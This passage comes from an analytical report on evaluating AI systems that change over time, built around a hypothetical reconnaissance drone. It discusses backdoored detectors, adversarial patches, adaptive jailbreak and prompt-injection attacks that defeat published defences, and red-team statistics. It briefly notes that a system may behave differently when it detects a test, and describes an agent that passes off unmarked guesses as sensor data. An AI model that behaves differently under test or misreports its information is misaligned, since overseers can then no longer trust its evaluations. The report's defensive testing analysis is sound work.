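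A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, including the acceptance criteria the change must meet. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

In the 2024 version, the agency gives examples of changes that may be suitable, such as retraining a model on new data of the same type or accepting images from another make of scanner. It recommends limiting the number of changes and making each specific enough to test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Manufacturers may propose changes that the software makes automatically, but the agency advises them to limit these clearly. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

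If an update fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. The final guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether it does (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A similar plan for the drone could let developers retrain the detector on new photographs from the same type of camera. Each new version would have to be non-inferior to the originally certified one, with a margin of 2 points, on 620 new clips that cover every pairwise combination of light, weather and vehicle type. A new camera or a new kind of target would require a full test. The plan would fix the decision rule before anyone sees the results, so developers couldn't choose a convenient margin afterwards.

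The FDA's rules partly fix the baseline for comparison. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the 2024 text requires them to compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This prevents small changes under one plan from lowering the standard for the next device. However, once the agency has cleared a modified version in a later application, that version can become the new baseline.

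Losses could therefore still add up over several rounds of clearance, although the agency wants to know the device's current performance each time. Within a single plan, the impact assessment offers some protection against this. FDA slides on the 2025 guidance call for manufacturers to assess the combined impact of their modifications as well as the benefits and risks of each one.

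## What if an adversary chooses the inputs?

An opponent uses an attack more often if the drone handles it badly, whereas the frequency of fog doesn't depend on how well the drone handles it. The operational profile then depends on the system's weaknesses and on how much the opponent has learned about them, so testers can't measure it beforehand as they might measure rainfall or traffic.

Suppose the drone succeeds with 99 per cent of ordinary vehicles and with 40 per cent of vehicles that somebody has disguised to fool it. If h is the share of disguised vehicles, the average success rate is

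0.99 × (1 − h) + 0.40 × h = 0.99 − 0.59h.

When 1 per cent of vehicles are disguised, the drone succeeds 98.4 per cent of the time. If the opponent raises the share to 50 per cent, the success rate falls to 69.5 per cent, although the drone is the same. The drone would meet an army's requirement of 80 per cent only while fewer than about one vehicle in three is disguised.

A large test with the original mix would give a false sense of precision. With about 984 successes among 1,000 vehicles and a uniform prior, the 95 per cent credible interval would run from 0.974 to 0.990. But only ten vehicles would be disguised, and if the drone succeeded with four of them, the interval for disguised vehicles would run from 0.17 to 0.69. Testers should report the two rates separately and stage extra trials with disguised vehicles.

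The opponent can also choose when to act. Change-point detection needs a run of failures, so it gives no warning if the opponent saves a disguise for one important convoy.

### Altered inputs and poisoned training data

In the six-set description, an evasion attack alters an input x, for instance by disguising a truck, and a poisoning attack alters the training data d and so the parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) also describes structural attackers, who change the situation around the data. Examples are a spammer who simply sends more spam and an opponent who sends more disguised trucks.

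Poisoning is particularly hard to find by testing. A poisoned detector may have a backdoor, meaning that it works normally except on images that contain a certain mark. Test images without the mark will not reveal the backdoor. Evidence about defences is also limited. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, found that only a small fraction of developers had tested their defences against recent attacks.

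Opponents can use stand-ins too. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* that models with different designs and training data often make mistakes on the same altered inputs. The detector in the drone pilots was public, so an opponent could study an exact copy. The more closely a stand-in matches the fielded system, the more it helps an opponent, just as it does the testers.

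### Averages and worst cases

The simplest way to report confidence is to assume an attack rate, h, and calculate the average. Testers who are unsure of the rate can put a prior on h. If the prior's mean is 0.10, the probability of success with the next vehicle is 93.1 per cent.

That figure is the same whether one vehicle in ten is always disguised or there is a one-in-ten chance that the opponent disguises every vehicle. In the second case, the drone has a one-in-ten chance of facing a mission on which it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. The calculation also treats h as a fixed property of the road, but the opponent can change it in response to the drone.

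A worst-case bound avoids assuming an attack rate. The tester states which alterations the opponent can make, and counts a case as a failure if any of them would cause an error. Campi and colleagues define the adversarial risk as

P(at least one permitted alteration of the case causes an error).

Suppose the detector recognizes 95 of 100 trucks without a disguise, but only 70 of the 100 no matter which permitted disguise is used. The adversarial risk is about 30 per cent, even if each disguise hides only a few trucks. Chance still decides which trucks appear, but the opponent picks the most effective disguise for each one.

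Campi and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on this risk from the training data alone. Their method applies to support vector regression, which fits a band around the data, and to related techniques, but not to neural networks like the drone's detector. It requires the training cases to be independent draws from the same distribution that later cases come from before the opponent alters them.

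Some defences for neural detectors come with proofs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which can certify that no attacker within a defined threat model can hide a particular object with a patch (a printed pattern). It lowers performance on unaltered images by less than 1 per cent.

Certified defences do not necessarily score best in tests. Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), using 94,000 images of patches on people. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding people and penalizes false reports. One test used YOLOv3, the detector from the drone pilots, with a single patch per scene. The detector scored 32 with no defence, 69 with either of two certified defences and 87 with the best uncertified one. The certified defences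 also needed limits on the number and size of the patches.

Defences with similar average scores across attacks can differ widely in their worst case. In the same benchmark, two uncertified defences for YOLOv3, LGS and NutNet, both averaged about 85, but against the most damaging attack LGS scored 62 and NutNet 81. A commander who expects the opponent to find the best attack should prefer NutNet, although it could score below 81 against an attack that the researchers didn't try.

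Any worst-case bound holds only for the stated set of attacks. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, points out that an attacker needs only one undefended route. A proof about small printed patches doesn't apply if the opponent covers the truck with branches. Testers could widen the set to include branches, but if they let the opponent hide the whole truck, the bound will be close to zero for any camera.

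### Modelling the opponent

Wach and colleagues want to quantify changes in adversarial actions, but their framework has no model of how an opponent decides what to do. Adversarial risk analysis provides one. The analyst puts a prior on the opponent's aims, knowledge and resources, and uses it to work out how likely each attack is.

*Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that conventional risk analysis can't represent an opponent's strategic thinking. Game theory does represent it, but usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which opponents have good reason to hide. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, add that game theory tends to lead to expensive defences because it assumes the opponent will do the most damage possible.

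For the drone, the testers begin by listing the opponent's options, which here are to disguise a truck or not. They then describe the decision from the opponent's side. Say that getting a truck past unseen is worth 1 to the opponent and that a disguise costs c. The opponent believes that a disguised truck will get past with probability b, and that an undisguised one will get past 1 per cent of the time. The opponent will therefore use a disguise if

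b − c > 0.01.

The testers know neither b nor c, so they give each a probability distribution. In this example, each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The testers draw many pairs of values at random and find the opponent's best choice for each pair.

| Opponent's belief that the disguise will work (b) | Cost of the disguise (c) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | Disguise |
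| 0.30 | 0.60 | No disguise |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | Disguise |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | No disguise |

Over many draws, the opponent chooses the disguise about 49 per cent of the time. The testers use this as the probability of the attack, and calculate how well the drone will do against this opponent's trucks:

0.51 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.40 = 0.70.

In general, for a defence d and possible attacks a, the expected result is

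ψ(d) = Σ P(a | d) × ψ(d, a),

where ψ(d, a) is how well the defence does against that attack. The testers repeat the calculation for each defence and choose the one with the best expected result.

Suppose the testers consider adding an infrared camera that raises the success rate against disguised trucks from 40 to 80 per cent. An opponent who sees the camera will probably have less faith in disguises, so the testers now let b lie between 0 and 0.5. The opponent then uses a disguise only 24 per cent of the time, and the expected success rate rises to 94 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the opponent had not reacted to the camera. The extra 4 or 5 points come from deterrence, which neither a fixed attack rate nor a worst-case bound takes into account.

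The opponent may also try to predict the testers' choices, and the testers may try to predict those predictions. Analysts call the number of such steps the level of thinking. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond the second level, except in highly structured games such as chess. Analysts can stop adding levels when they have no more information to use, or they can divide probability among several kinds of opponent. For example, they might give a one-third probability each to an opponent who seeks a game-theoretic equilibrium, one who doesn't think strategically, and one who plans against a non-strategic defender.

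Rios Insua and colleagues tested adversarial risk analysis on a spam filter. An ordinary filter missed 19 per cent of spam, and 50 per cent when spammers made small changes to their messages. A filter that used adversarial risk analysis missed 18 per cent of the altered spam. Its overall accuracy under attack was 92 per cent, higher than the ordinary filter's 89 per cent without an attack. However, the researchers tested it against the kind of attack they had modelled, which is the most favourable case. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues later made the method practical for larger models by simulating attacks during training (*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, 2020).

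The weakest assumption is that the testers know roughly what the opponent can do and believes. In the drone example, suppose disguises turn out to cost at most 0.2, and the opponent has learned that they work 60 per cent of the time. The opponent will then always use one, and the success rate will be 40 per cent instead of 70. Flying the drone more often would not correct this error, because the flights provide information only about the drone, not the opponent's costs.

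An incomplete list of attacks is worse still. If the opponent has a third tactic that the drone detects only 10 per cent of the time, and the testers haven't thought of it, their calculation gives it zero probability however many draws they make. Rios Insua and colleagues treat the choice of permitted attacks as an open problem. Much of the early research on attacks against image classifiers assumed changes too small for people to notice, but other researchers later fooled classifiers with a printed sticker that anyone could see.

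Testers can learn something from past attacks, but records of those attacks are likely to be biased. Suppose the opponent disguises half of all trucks. The drone detects 99 per cent of the undisguised trucks and 40 per cent of the disguised ones, so only 29 per cent of the trucks it detects are disguised. Testers who relied on its detections would put the attack rate at 29 per cent instead of 50. They would do better to report the worst-case detection rate of 40 per cent alongside the expected rate of 70 per cent, so that the commander can see how much the expected rate depends on the model of the opponent.

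### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All these calculations use the 40 per cent success rate against disguises, which may be too high. Testers often measure robustness with a fixed collection of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works.

Most of the recent measurements of this difference come from language models. Attackers try to make these models give forbidden answers (jailbreaking) or hide instructions in documents and web pages that the models read (prompt injection). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and other methods that adjust an attack in response to its results, and ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Adaptive attacks succeeded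 more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

One defence that had allowed 2 per cent of fixed attacks to succeed allowed 96 per cent of adaptive ones. Even the most resistant of four filters let 71 per cent through. Automated search succeeded against a defence called MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95 per cent with it.

These figures show that determined attackers can break the defences, but not how often ordinary attackers would. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They also warn that results for different defences may not be comparable.

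He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on two small language models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. For each defence, they took the most successful attack of each kind. On one model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the adaptive ones 41.8 per cent. On the other model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

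Part of that gap may come from the choice of test cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 they had selected as vulnerable. They also trained a new defence that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10 per cent. This is encouraging, but an attack designed specifically for that defence may do better.

The gap also exists for much stronger models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.2 per cent against a later update of Fable 5. The study attributes much of Fable 5's low figure to the model refusing to engage at all, which differs from resisting an attack while remaining useful.

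A low attack success rate can still matter if the attacker can try again. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of safety. At a minimum, testers need to state how many attempts the attacker was allowed for each figure and what counts as a success.

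Image detectors show a similar pattern, although the evidence is less precise. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed some patch defences but hardly affected others. The more resistant defences included some that use complex or partly random models, which make it hard for an attacker to calculate how to improve an attack. These defences may have held only because the attacks were not good enough. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that testing at a single attack strength can make a failed attack look like real robustness.

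A broader collection of fixed attacks helps, but not reliably. Zheng and colleagues retrained several defences on their larger collection, then tested them against types of patch that the collection did not contain. Against one type, average precision rose from 4 to 71 with a defence called SAC, but only from 18 to 22 with another defence.

It's unclear how large the gap would be for the drone. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes attacks on overhead detectors as relatively underexplored. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, printed patches became less effective as the camera moved back to 9 metres. This may make a high-flying drone harder to fool, but the tests involved people photographed with a phone, so they resemble the drone's case only loosely.

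### What a clean red-team exercise justifies

A red team is a group of people an organisation asks to attack its own system. If they find nothing, the system may be robust or the team may not have been good enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to weigh these explanations with Bayes' theorem.

Let q₁ be the probability that one red-team campaign finds a serious failure if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it finds one if the system is acceptably safe. An acceptable system can still fail occasionally, so q₀ is rarely zero. After n independent campaigns that find nothing,

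odds that the system is unsafe = prior odds × [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]^n.

The table shows the result for assessors who initially give the system a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe.

| Red team | q₁ | q₀ | Chance that the system is unsafe after one clean campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and discriminating | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% | Less than 0.01% |
| Finds failures in nearly every system | 0.90 | 0.85 | 40% | 12% |
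| Rarely finds anything | 0.20 | 0.02 | 45% | 27% |

A single campaign by a good team can therefore be more informative than five by a weak one. A high attack success rate alone does not make a team's results informative. The team in the middle row finds failures in 90 per cent of unsafe systems but also in 85 per cent of acceptable ones, so its results do little to distinguish the two.

Kaur emphasizes that n is the number of campaigns, not individual attempts. An expert who tries 100 attacks, each based on the result of the last, has run one campaign. A second campaign requires a different person or a fresh start, with no information carried over. Counting the 100 attempts as independent trials would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

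Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a system they know has a serious weakness. They could give the red team several drones with planted flaws, without saying which ones, and see how many flaws the team finds. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference systems but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. The estimate will be too high if the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, or if the real system behaves differently when it detects a test.

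The results of Nasr and colleagues give a rough idea of q₁ for automated attacks. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded every time and automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, so an automated search would miss about 31 per cent of the cases that people can break. Suppose assessors are 90 per cent sure that a new defence is breakable, and that a search never reports a break in an unbreakable one. If the search finds nothing, their confidence should fall only to 74 per cent.

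Testing can't prove that a defence is robust, as Nasr and colleagues say, but a clean result from a team with a high q₁ is still good evidence that it is. How strong that evidence is depends on how the team's effort compares with the opponent's. Suppose a day's work by one attacker, starting from scratch, has a 1 per cent chance of finding a weakness. A red team that makes 50 such attempts has a 61 per cent chance of missing it, while an opponent who makes 500 has a 99 per cent chance of finding it.

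If testers try a fixed set of 520 independent attack prompts and get no harmful answers, they can be 95 per cent confident that the harm rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. Kaur points out that this puts no limit on the harm rate in real use unless testers can show how the real inputs relate to the tested ones. An opponent may choose inputs that hardly appeared in the test.

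If the red team finds a failure and can reproduce it, the testers know that the system can fail in that way, but not how often it will. After the developers repair the system, the red team has to search again, because the repair may have created new weaknesses and the earlier campaigns tested a different version.

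## How much testing is enough?

If every repair or update requires another round of testing, someone has to decide how long each round should last. Giving testers more information about the system may shorten the rounds. Freeman and Wach hypothesize that testers need fewer trials if they have access to the trained model, fewer still if they also have its training data and learning algorithm, and fewest if they have the design models of the whole system.

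Suppliers often treat their models and data as trade secrets, so a government has to negotiate for the right to see them and usually has to pay for it. Freeman and Wach expect acquisition to cost least when the government best balances spending on these data rights with spending on tests.

### The onion model

Freeman and Wach describe knowledge of a system as an onion with four layers. In the outermost layer, testers know only the mission. Further in, they learn the functional architecture, then the cognitive functions of the "agent" (for the drone, its detector), and finally the physical implementation.

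A government can't buy these layers directly, but it can buy models, data and documents that reveal them. The table shows what each purchase might let the drone's testers do.

| What testers have | What they could do with it |
|---|---|
| Only the finished drone | Show it vehicles and compare its alerts with what passed |
| The trained model as well | Run the detector on their own computers and calculate which parts of an image affect its answer |
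| The training data and algorithm as well | Look for missing conditions, such as trucks at dusk, and rehearse an update |
| The design models as well | Trace how a late detection would delay the alert to the operator |

Freeman and Wach did not measure how many trials these methods save. The pilots with soccer video and street traffic did not compare testers with different levels of access. The researchers propose varying what testers know and how complex the system and its surroundings are, then finding the smallest adequate test in each case.

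### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. Suppose fielding the drone is worth $10 million if it is good and −$30 million if it is bad, and holding it back is worth $0. A test is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the drone is good or bad.

If the testers think there is a 0.7 chance that the drone is good, fielding it untested has an expected value of

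0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2,

so they would hold it back and get 0. With the test, they can field the drone only if it passes. The probability that it is good and passes is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability that it is bad and passes is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The expected value is now

0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 30 = 5.4,

so the test is worth 5.4.

Now suppose the testers first inspect the model and its training data, and what they find raises the chance to 0.95. Fielding the drone untested is then worth 8.0. Testing it first is worth 8.4, so the same test adds only 0.4. Access to the model and its data could therefore reduce the need for testing.

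| Chance that the drone is good | Value without the test | Value with the test | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 (hold back) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 (hold back) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.70 | 0 (hold back) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 (either choice) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 (field) | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.98 | 9.2 (field) | 9.2 | 0 |

The test is most valuable at 0.75, where fielding the drone and holding it back are equally good choices. Below 0.25, the testers would hold the drone back even if it passed, and above about 0.96, they would field it even if it failed.

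### When inspection calls for more tests

Inspection can also reduce confidence. Suppose the testers start with an estimate of 0.95, then discover that the training photographs included almost no vehicles at dusk and lower it to 0.7. This raises the value of the test from 0.4 to 5.4. Inspection has increased the amount of testing they should do, because their earlier confidence was misplaced.

Testers can't expect an inspection to raise their confidence on average, because if they did, they should already be more confident. If an inspection has an even chance of raising their confidence from 0.70 to 0.95, the other outcome must lower it to 0.45, so that the average stays at 0.70.

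The next table shows what the army should pay for access, calculated using this inspection. It assumes that the army can run the test at most once and that the inspection's errors are independent of the test's.

| Cost of the test | Best value without access | Best value with access, before paying for it | Most the army should pay for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
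| 5 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

When the test costs 3, an army without access should run it and expect 5.4 − 3 = 2.4. An army with access should field the drone after a good inspection, which is worth 8, and hold it back after a bad one, which is worth 0, for an average of 4. The test isn't worth its cost after either result. When the test costs only 1, an army with access should run it after a bad inspection, so access saves less. Data rights are therefore most valuable for systems that are expensive to test.

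### Does access help testers predict failures?

These figures hold only if the inspection reveals something about how the drone will behave. If it doesn't, the probability stays at 0.7 and access is worth nothing, however many documents the supplier hands over. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems acknowledges that researchers have a limited theoretical understanding of machine-learning models, and that this understanding has not yet produced practical tools for mapping the conditions in which a model performs well.

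The guidebook still recommends looking inside models, because a system can pass a small number of tests by luck. One method, the saliency map, calculates how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input value. If the drone's detector responded mainly to the asphalt around a truck, a saliency map could show this even if every test took place above a paved road.

Another method, "drop column", removes one input variable at a time, retrains the model and measures how much its outputs change. Testers need the training data and the algorithm to use it. A third method, Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME), makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so testers can learn something about what influences a model's outputs without buying the right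 to see its parameters.

A saliency map or a LIME formula explains the model's behaviour near one input. A detector's failures may be scattered unpredictably, so a sensible explanation for one truck does not guarantee that the detector will be right about the next.

Two experiments from earlier sections support part of the hypothesis. In the work by Nasr and colleagues, information about how the MELON defence worked raised the success rate of automated search from 76 to 95 per cent. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of containing a weakness, and that searches find it at these rates if it exists and never report one that isn't there. If a search without the information finds nothing, the chance of a weakness falls to 19 per cent. If a search with the information finds nothing, it falls to 5 per cent, about the same as after two independent searches without it.

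In the other experiment, Cody and colleagues used the training data to pick out rotated digits that a neural network was more likely to get wrong, but this did not show how well the network would do overall. Neither experiment measured how many trials testers save when they estimate a success rate.

Access could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed if it justified more confidence beforehand. In the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, raising that confidence from 10 to 90 per cent reduced the number of failure-free trials required from 569 to 83. But an assessor would need evidence that systems which look good on inspection usually turn out to be good, and a persuasive diagram of the detector's attention doesn't provide it.

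A supplier's records may be easier to use than the model's parameters. According to the guidebook, a system's performance history during development can indicate how much its behaviour is likely to change with later upgrades. Testers need this information to choose a discount weight. Access to the software also allows more faithful simulation, because a simulation that uses a substitute can miss important failures.

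The guidebook suggests that a government could ask for bids with different levels of data sharing, while testers estimate how much time or money each level would save. The bids would give the price of access, but the estimated savings would depend on the testers' judgement until somebody runs the comparison that Freeman and Wach proposed.

### Choosing the next test

Testers with any level of access can decide after each result whether another test is worth its cost. *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed, 2024) describes a method called Dynamo, which the US company Metron developed with support from the Pentagon's operational test office. Dynamo expresses the value of a system and the cost of testing it in the same units.

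In the simplest example, a system costs $400 million to build and has a 50 per cent chance of being good. It is worth $1 billion if it is good and nothing otherwise, so building it untested has an expected value of $100 million. If a test could settle whether the system was good, the government would build it only if it was, and the expected value before paying for the test would rise to $300 million. The test is therefore worth paying up to $200 million for, and the government should run it if it costs $20 million.

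Real tests rarely settle the question, so testers may need several. Looking only one test ahead can make them stop too early. Suppose each test of the drone costs 0.5, the results are independent, and the testers begin with a 0.7 chance that the drone is good. If the drone passes the first test, that chance rises to 0.955. A second test on its own would then add only 0.27, less than it costs. But if the drone failed the second test, the chance would return to 0.7, where a third test is worth 5.4. With this possibility included, the second test is worth 0.44 more than it costs.

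The best rule in this case is to keep testing until the numbers of passes and failures differ by two. It takes 2.4 tests on average and is worth 5.6 after costs, compared with 4.9 for a single test. If each test cost 3, the best rule would be to stop after one.

Ferry (2023), in *Experimental Design for Operational Utility*, gives the general calculation for a system that either hits or misses. If the current distribution for its hit rate is Beta(α, β), the value of the best decision is the largest of three numbers:

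- accept: U(α, β)
- reject: 0
- test again: [α ÷ (α + β)] × V(α + 1, β) + [β ÷ (α + β)] × V(α, β + 1) − c.

U is the value of accepting the system given what is known now, V is the value of the best decision after the next result, and c is the cost of a test. Testers work backwards from the last test they are allowed, when V is the larger of U and 0.

Ferry applied this to a system that could be tested up to 100 times, and valued the system in three ways. The first values acceptance at 20 if there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the hit rate exceeds 0.8, and at −10 otherwise. The second assumes that users will eventually learn the true hit rate from experience. The third assumes that they will have to rely on the test results to decide when to use the system.

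After 5 hits and 20 misses, all three lead to rejecting the system. After 70 hits and 5 misses, the first two lead to accepting it. With tests costing 0.01 each, the third leads to more testing, because a more precise estimate would help users decide when to rely on the system.

When Ferry made the tests ten times more expensive, the recommended amount of testing fell sharply under the second and third methods. It fell only modestly under the pass mark, because barely passing was worth so much more than barely failing. Under the pass mark, testing could be worthwhile even when the system needed dozens of hits in a row to pass. A rigid requirement can therefore waste trials on a difference that hardly matters in use.

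Testers who care only about precision can waste trials too. If the requirement is an 80 per cent success rate and they are already nearly certain that the drone's rate lies between 85 and 95 per cent, narrowing that range won't change a simple decision to accept or reject the drone.

More testing also can't remove variability in the system itself. Ferry and colleagues give the example of a radar that locates where a weapon was fired from. Suppose that a vast number of trials in one environment show that 95 per cent of its errors lie between 5 and 80 metres. If engineers thought this range was too wide, they would have to improve the radar, because more trials would only confirm the range.

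Dynamo was still a research prototype in 2024, and its developers acknowledged several obstacles. Organizers usually fix the trials in a test event beforehand, and they save little money by stopping early. Officials also have to state what success and failure are worth, which they may be reluctant to do. Calculating every possible sequence of tests exactly takes too much computing for all but simple systems, so testers need approximations.

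### Testing a system that will change again

The calculations so far assume that the drone doesn't change. Suppose instead that the developers replace the detector every month, and that the test's value of 5.4 is spread evenly over a year of service. Unless the result also provides information about the next version, testing one version is worth only 0.45, so a test that costs 0.5 would no longer be worth running.

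Testers can recover some of that value by carrying results forward. In Ferry's example, an imaginary earlier round produced 12 hits and 2 misses. Ferry multiplied both counts by a discount weight of 0.75 because the system and its environment had changed. Adding the discounted counts to a uniform prior gives Beta(10, 2.5).

How often testers test a system should also depend on how often it changes. In their slides, Lanus and colleagues recommend one test at the end of development for a static system, periodic tests for one that developers update at intervals, and nearly continuous testing for one that learns in use. Testers can't check every input to a system that learns in use, so they need triggers for testing. Testers who test less often than developers update the system will miss faults.

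### Permission in stages

An army can field a drone under a restricted licence before it is ready for unrestricted use. Suppose that using the drone only in light winds and over flat ground is worth 4 if the drone is good and −5 if it is bad. At a 0.7 chance that it is good, restricted use has an expected value of 1.3, compared with −2 for unrestricted use. The army can then collect more evidence while the drone is in use.

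Tate and colleagues base each licence on "dependability cases". A case consists of a claim, such as "the drone will not hit buildings in light winds", the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The evidence can include mathematical proofs, test results, earlier use of the same components and the system's record in similar conditions. Licences can also cover different degrees of autonomy, so the drone might fly under close human control before it chooses its own path.

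A good record in light winds may be weak evidence of how the drone will handle gusts, so each extension still needs its own evidence. Tate and colleagues warn of a "double effort" if requirements change during development, because engineers have to change the design and then license it again, possibly with different limits. They want a theory of how to combine evidence about separate components, so that testers do not have to re-examine everything when one component changes. That would work well for the drone's radio or battery, but would help less with a retrained detector, whose behaviour can change for any kind of vehicle.

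### What US defence guidance asks for after a change

Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. Under the February 2025 guidebook, testers should plan to test a system after it enters service, looking for unexpected behaviour and for drift, which they can often detect by comparing recent inputs with the training and test data.

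When developers deliberately change the model, testers may need to update their data sets and performance measures. The new data and the revised model may need verification, validation and accreditation again. Testers should also consider whether to reassess the whole system and, for autonomous weapons, whether to recertify that it complies with the department's directive.

The guidebook therefore recommends that programmes keep test teams and equipment they might otherwise give up, and leave diagnostic instruments in the fielded system. The reason it gives is that developers generally can't predict how much retraining will change a model's performance, or in what way. It warns that the extra rounds of testing are expected to increase costs and delays. It also calls for evaluations that apply beyond the versions tested, and instructs testers to keep data from the whole development history.

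The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue during use. It calls for an independent set of test data that developers never see and grows over time. In September 2025, the department's guidebook on autonomous systems added guidance on continuous testing and certifying systems for particular tasks, which resembles staged licensing.

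Policy in 2026 put more weight on speed. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that a Pentagon strategy released in January created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most capable new AI models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum signed in June made assurance one of its four pillars but, they say, did not name an office to provide it or direct funding to it. They argue that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because operators will stop using systems whose failures nobody has identified.

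The calculation for the drone shows when a deadline of this kind makes sense. Suppose a version is useful for a year and testing takes up one month of that year. At a 0.95 chance that the drone is good, testing first gives 8.4 × 11/12 = 7.7, which is less than the 8.0 from fielding it immediately. At 0.7, testing first gives 4.95, while fielding it untested gives −2. Skipping the test is reasonable only if officials already have strong evidence that the new version is good, and a model's recent release is not evidence of that.

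Some legislators want more oversight of models already in use. In October 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a bill that would direct the defence secretary to create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

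## Does the approach work for language models and agents?

A large language model writes text piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out tasks with software tools. Suppose the army adds an agent to the drone's ground station. The agent reads the detector's alerts, checks each one against a map and a traffic log, and writes a warning for the operator. Testers want to know how often the operator will get a correct warning in time.

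### An agent as a network of components

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of which write software. It describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that connects the model to the world. The harness sends the model a prompt, carries out the action specified in the model's output, returns the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. It also manages the agent's memory and permissions. The smallest harness in the study has about 100 lines of code and one tool, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools.

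Each component can change while the model's weights (its learned parameters) stay the same. An outside tester can see only some of these changes.

| Component | In the drone operator's agent | A change that leaves the weights alone | Can an outside tester see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | A supplier runs the model on its own computers | The supplier alters a filter or a setting | Usually only if the supplier announces it |
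| Instructions | "Warn the operator of any vehicle near the gate" | Somebody rewords them | Yes for the army's instructions, but not for any that the supplier adds |
| Memory | Notes on earlier traffic | The agent adds notes every day | Yes, if the army stores them |
| Tools | Map, traffic log, radio | The map's owner changes its data | The list of tools is visible, but the inside of an outside service is not |
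| Harness | The loop, time limits and permissions | An update shortens the time limit | Yes, if the army runs the harness and can read its code |

Memory makes agents particularly hard to test because it is a state in Zeigler's sense. Two copies of an agent with the same version number can respond differently to the same alert if one has a month of notes and the other has none. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and hands it from one watch to the next. The agent passes on its own guesses along with the sensor data, without marking which is which. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test, but the agent is no longer in the state that the testers examined.

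Harnesses also change quickly. Barbaste and colleagues had examined eight of the same systems three months earlier, and by July 2026 they had to substantially revise three of their general observations.

Testers who can't see a change can look for its effects by running the same set of tasks every week and applying a change-point method such as CUSUM to the scores. Few software tools for testing machine-learning models help with this. Of the 57 that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, only 8.8 per cent warn users when a score falls between runs, and 22.8 per cent calculate the uncertainty in a score.

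### Which set-up does a score describe?

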